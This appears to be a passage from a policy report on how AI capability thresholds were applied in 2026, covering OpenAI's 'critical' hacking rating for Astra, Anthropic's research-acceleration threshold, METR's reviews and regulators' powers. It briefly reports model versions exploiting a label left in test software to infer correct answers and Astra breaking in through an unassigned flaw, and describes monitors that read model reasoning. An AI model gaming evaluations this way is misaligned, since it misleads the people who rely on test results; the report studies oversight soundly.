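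Test results from frontier models can help regulators choose which smaller models to test. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed models in hacking ability by six to seven months, according to an October 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. When a frontier model first passes a hacking test, regulators should therefore expect a downloadable model to pass it about half a year later, possibly with much less training compute.

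### The missing data

On present evidence, tests identify dangerous models better than compute does, but compute is better for deciding early, and with little effort, which developers have to run the tests. Researchers can still only guess how much a compute threshold misses, because nobody has tested a representative sample of the models below it. They know of a few striking cases, such as DeepSeek, but those attract attention and may not be typical.

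Such a study would need each model's true training compute, broken down by stage, and its results on the same tests of dangerous abilities under the same conditions. Epoch's database doesn't contain all of this. Where Epoch inferred a model's compute from its benchmark scores, using that figure to test whether compute predicts scores would be circular. The European Commission is better placed because developers have to notify it of models above 10^25 FLOP. However, developers report their own figures, and Ansari points out in the paper on hardware that no government has an independent technical means of checking them.

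The sample should include a few dozen randomly chosen models below 10^25 FLOP, and several teams with different budgets should test each one. If the better-funded teams found many abilities that the others missed, a single test would be too unreliable a basis for legal duties. If almost none of the smaller models could attack a well-defended network or give a novice real help with a pathogen, the European threshold would be a good filter, and the Commission could consider raising it. If even one in twenty could, lawmakers would have to lower the threshold or stop relying on compute to decide which models to test.

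## Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

For most thresholds in force in 2026, the developer decides whether its model has crossed the threshold. But the director of the National Security Agency applies the classified American hacking test, and the old contract between Microsoft and OpenAI would also have used outside judges, in the form of an expert panel. A threshold that a company applies to itself can still constrain it, provided that outsiders can tell when the company has misapplied it and can respond. OpenAI and Anthropic each declared a threshold met in the autumn of 2026, with very different consequences.

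### OpenAI's "critical" rating for Astra

A model reaches OpenAI's "critical" level for hacking if it can exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold.

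Some of the evidence came from ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says memory may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but broke in through a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. On that test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unreported flaws.

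OpenAI's security experts also gave Astra a goal, some source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 helper agents, and supervised without offering advice. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack. In a separate trial, it went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

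The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

A company that wanted to avoid the rating could have made a reasonable case from these results, because one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, and Irregular's finding casts some doubt on whether the "hardened" criterion was met. OpenAI took the stricter reading. The rating may have helped advertise the model, since security firms want the strongest one available, but the company also lost time and sales because of it.

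Because critical models need safeguards during development too, OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet new security rules, encrypted the saved copies of the model, and ran monitors that read Astra's reasoning whenever it used tools. Staff could not use a new version internally until it had passed alignment tests. (OpenAI had already stopped some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and it restarted one large run only on 28 August. That delay was a response to the attack more than to the rating.)

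OpenAI released Astra in stages. Organisations in its Daybreak programme got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days, Fried reported. Only a small group of testers got its most advanced hacking abilities. Everyone else got a version with monitors that can halt a task if the model appears to be acting without authority. According to Constantin, Altman said the release had taken longer than hoped.

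It was also OpenAI that decided Astra was now safe enough. Its staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and its leaders judged the safeguards sufficient. The agreements with the attorneys general allow the nonprofit's safety committee to halt a release, but the public saw only a summary of the evidence.

OpenAI has even more discretion in biology, where it chooses the pass marks. In one of its four tests for the critical level, a model must predict how mutations change the function of a human protein. Astra scored 0.40, below the pass mark of 0.60 that OpenAI had set after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra also fell short on the other three tests. OpenAI says the pass marks were difficult to set and expects to change them. It also retired two older tests. In one, some versions of the model had used a label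 left in the software to work out how many answers were correct.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of research, so the company can meet it without any single model being dangerous. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, gives two ways to meet it. In the first, AI models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the second, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. This pace must also be double the fastest that the company sustained over at least three generations of models without such help. It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

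Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient:

one normal year: 3 × 3 = 9

two normal years: 9 × 9 = 81

To meet the threshold, Anthropic would therefore need an 81-fold gain in a single year, not an 18-fold one.

Anthropic declared in the filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of that filing. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on anything it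 had observed in current models. It also deleted a sentence stating that none of its current models exceeded the threshold.

A day earlier, Anthropic had judged in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a model and the other is about where the research is heading.

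Acting on expectations is sensible here, because benchmarks show faster progress only after researchers have built the better models, and a company that waited for proof would start its precautions late. But outsiders can't check a forecast without seeing what went into it, and Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much faster it expected progress to become, or when.

The consequences were less visible than at OpenAI. Anthropic told investors that it was evaluating the implications and would publish more. Two days later, Zinner had found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Under the policy, Anthropic plans several measures, none of which requires a pause. It plans to keep records of all critical AI development and have AI systems search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. It also plans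 ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and public reports on all of this with outside review.

The policy also describes much stricter measures for this stage, including controls that even a company's chief executive could not bypass. Anthropic recommends these to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Meeting the threshold therefore obliges Anthropic to do more security and safety work and to explain itself, but does not require it to slow down.

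### Thresholds that changed as models approached them

A company that sets its own thresholds can also change them. Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its policy, so its revisions are the easiest to examine.

| Date | What Anthropic changed | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Allowed six months between rounds of testing instead of three | To avoid rushed tests; the latest round had been three days late |
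| 31 March 2025 | Split its threshold for AI research into two: automating entry-level work, and dramatically speeding up progress | To clarify which abilities call for stronger safeguards |
| 24 February 2026 | Rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause | A careful company that paused alone might leave the least careful ones to set the pace |
| 2 April 2026 | Specified that "doubling" refers to progress in capabilities, not to researchers' productivity | Readers had pointed out that the wording was unclear |
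| 26 May 2026 | Revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | To match the threat it was worried about more closely |

The timing of Anthropic's policy change in February looks bad. On 10 February the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating entry-level research, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, and the current version has no threshold at that level. According to Semafor, the old policy would have required Anthropic to stop training a model that reached a particular threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe.

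Anthropic's argument about competitors deserves serious consideration because a pause by one company does little good if a less careful rival takes its place. But Anthropic could have raised the same argument in 2023, when it made the pledge. A pledge matters most when keeping it requires sacrifice, and Anthropic dropped this one when that was about to happen.

The April clarification had a larger effect than Anthropic's description of it as minor suggests. Ajeya Cotra works at the evaluation organisation METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more productive researchers must become before progress in capabilities doubles. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside growing compute, so they would have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes experiments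 as well as labour. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments doesn't change, the necessary increase in labour is the square of the increase in speed:

2² = 4 to 3² = 9

Researchers would therefore have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra thinks the figure today is closer to ten times, because the easiest improvements have already been made. If "doubling" had meant doubling productivity, Anthropic would have met its threshold long before November.

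Even so, the clarification was fair. The February text had already described compressing two years of AI progress into one, which fits the stricter meaning better. Anthropic also still had to declare the threshold met seven months later, even under the new wording.

### The case for letting companies judge

Developers know their models best. OpenAI's staff could test Astra with its refusals and other safeguards switched off months before it went on sale, and they knew which tests resembled its training data. They could also act quickly, and OpenAI warned the public within days of its first worrying results. An outside examiner would probably have needed longer than that to negotiate access.

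Confidentiality is a good reason too. Details of working attacks would help criminals, and details of how Anthropic's research has sped up could help its rivals speed up as well, which would defeat the purpose of a safety threshold.

However, developers have a conflict of interest. Every month that a release is delayed costs the developer revenue and may let competitors overtake it. The people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold often own shares in the company, which can affect how they interpret an ambiguous result even if they act in good faith.

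These objections apply more strongly when a company declares that its model is still below a threshold, because that finding saves it money. Outsiders have more reason to believe a company that declares its model dangerous enough to need restrictions, since doing so is against its commercial interests. Outside evaluators should therefore spend most of their time checking below-threshold findings.

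### METR at Anthropic

METR has done this three times for Anthropic's 2026 risk reports, in which the company argues that its models' risks are acceptable. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the February report's section on automated research. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, and it judged the report's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

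The second review, in October, covered the risk that Anthropic's models might pursue goals of their own. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither.

METR had much closer access to the research for its November assessment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

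METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published measurement was a composite benchmark score, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The lower figure could mean that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

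Since 2 lies well inside the confidence interval, this measurement can't settle whether Anthropic has met a threshold of 2, so somebody has to exercise judgement. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change.

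Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, and it could publish its main conclusions freely. These terms were better than those it had in October, but Anthropic still decided which evidence the public could see.

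METR published its third review the same day, covering the August report's section on automated research. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less sure in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private figures and thought that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

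The gap between 1.97 and 2 has no practical effect on anyone's safety. The omission of Anthropic's doubt is more serious, because it made a close call look like a clear pass. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not.

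Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted assessment, read the public version on 6 November and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met four days later. It had told investors on 2 November that this might be imminent, so METR may have had little influence on the decision. But anyone who had read METR's work would have found it hard to believe that the threshold was still far away.

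Anthropic has made its reviewers somewhat more independent. Since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of its directors, has been able to request outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewer. An evaluator such as METR can disagree with Anthropic in public, but it still can't compel the company to produce a document or change a decision. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is a good argument against publishing the evidence, but a weak one against showing all of it to a regulator with a duty of secrecy.

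### What regulators can check

American officials reviewed Astra under the voluntary federal framework before its launch. According to Constantin, Brockman told reporters that the officials had asked for no changes.

California's law gives the state more power, but mostly after the fact. Under SB 53, a developer calculates for itself whether it has used more than 10^26 operations, and no agency routinely checks the result. The state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that only just meets the law's $500 million revenue test.

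The attorney general would probably learn of a false compute figure from an employee. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against staff who report safety risks or legal violations, requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, and entitles successful whistleblowers to their legal fees. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The developer also makes the initial judgement about whether an event counts as a critical safety incident.

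The attorney general can also enforce the safety framework that a large developer publishes under SB 53. However, a developer can avoid being held to a promise by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the new version within 30 days, or by keeping its most ambitious promises in a different document. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, uses "catastrophic risk" there in its ordinary sense rather than California's, and addresses SB 53 in separate compliance documents. The attorney general could therefore enforce the research threshold only if Anthropic had repeated it in those documents, or perhaps if the company had misled the public about it.

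New York's amended RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. When Governor Hochul signed the original act, the plan included an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. A permanent office could build the expertise to question a developer's figures, whereas an attorney general's staff may see such a case only once in several years.

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since August its AI Office has been able to demand the records behind a compute figure and, if those aren't enough, to test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, which is enough to influence a decision about a release.

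But the Commission can begin its own evaluation of a model only once the model is on the market, as Constantin points out. It could not have tested Astra in August, when OpenAI was deciding whether the model was critical. These powers also don't help much with a threshold like Anthropic's, which concerns the pace of research inside a company and may be met before there is a product to test.

### What a court could add

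A court can make people answer questions under oath, which neither METR nor a voluntary federal review can do. OpenAI's safety committee had twice asked for a model to be delayed, and the public learned this only because the committee's chair testified about it in May 2026. A developer can also ask the EU's courts to overturn the Commission's classification of its model or to change a fine, so judges there may eventually have to interpret "high-impact capabilities" and "systemic risk".

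On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The state can make that allegation without SB 53, because companies can be liable under older laws for harm they should have foreseen. A claim under SB 53 would require the state to prove that OpenAI had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had broken a specific duty, such as following its published framework or reporting an incident on time. The court would have to examine OpenAI's compute records and decide what its framework required. A claim under general law would not test the definition of a frontier model, but the state could still demand OpenAI's internal records and question the staff who decided that stopping the evaluation was not required.
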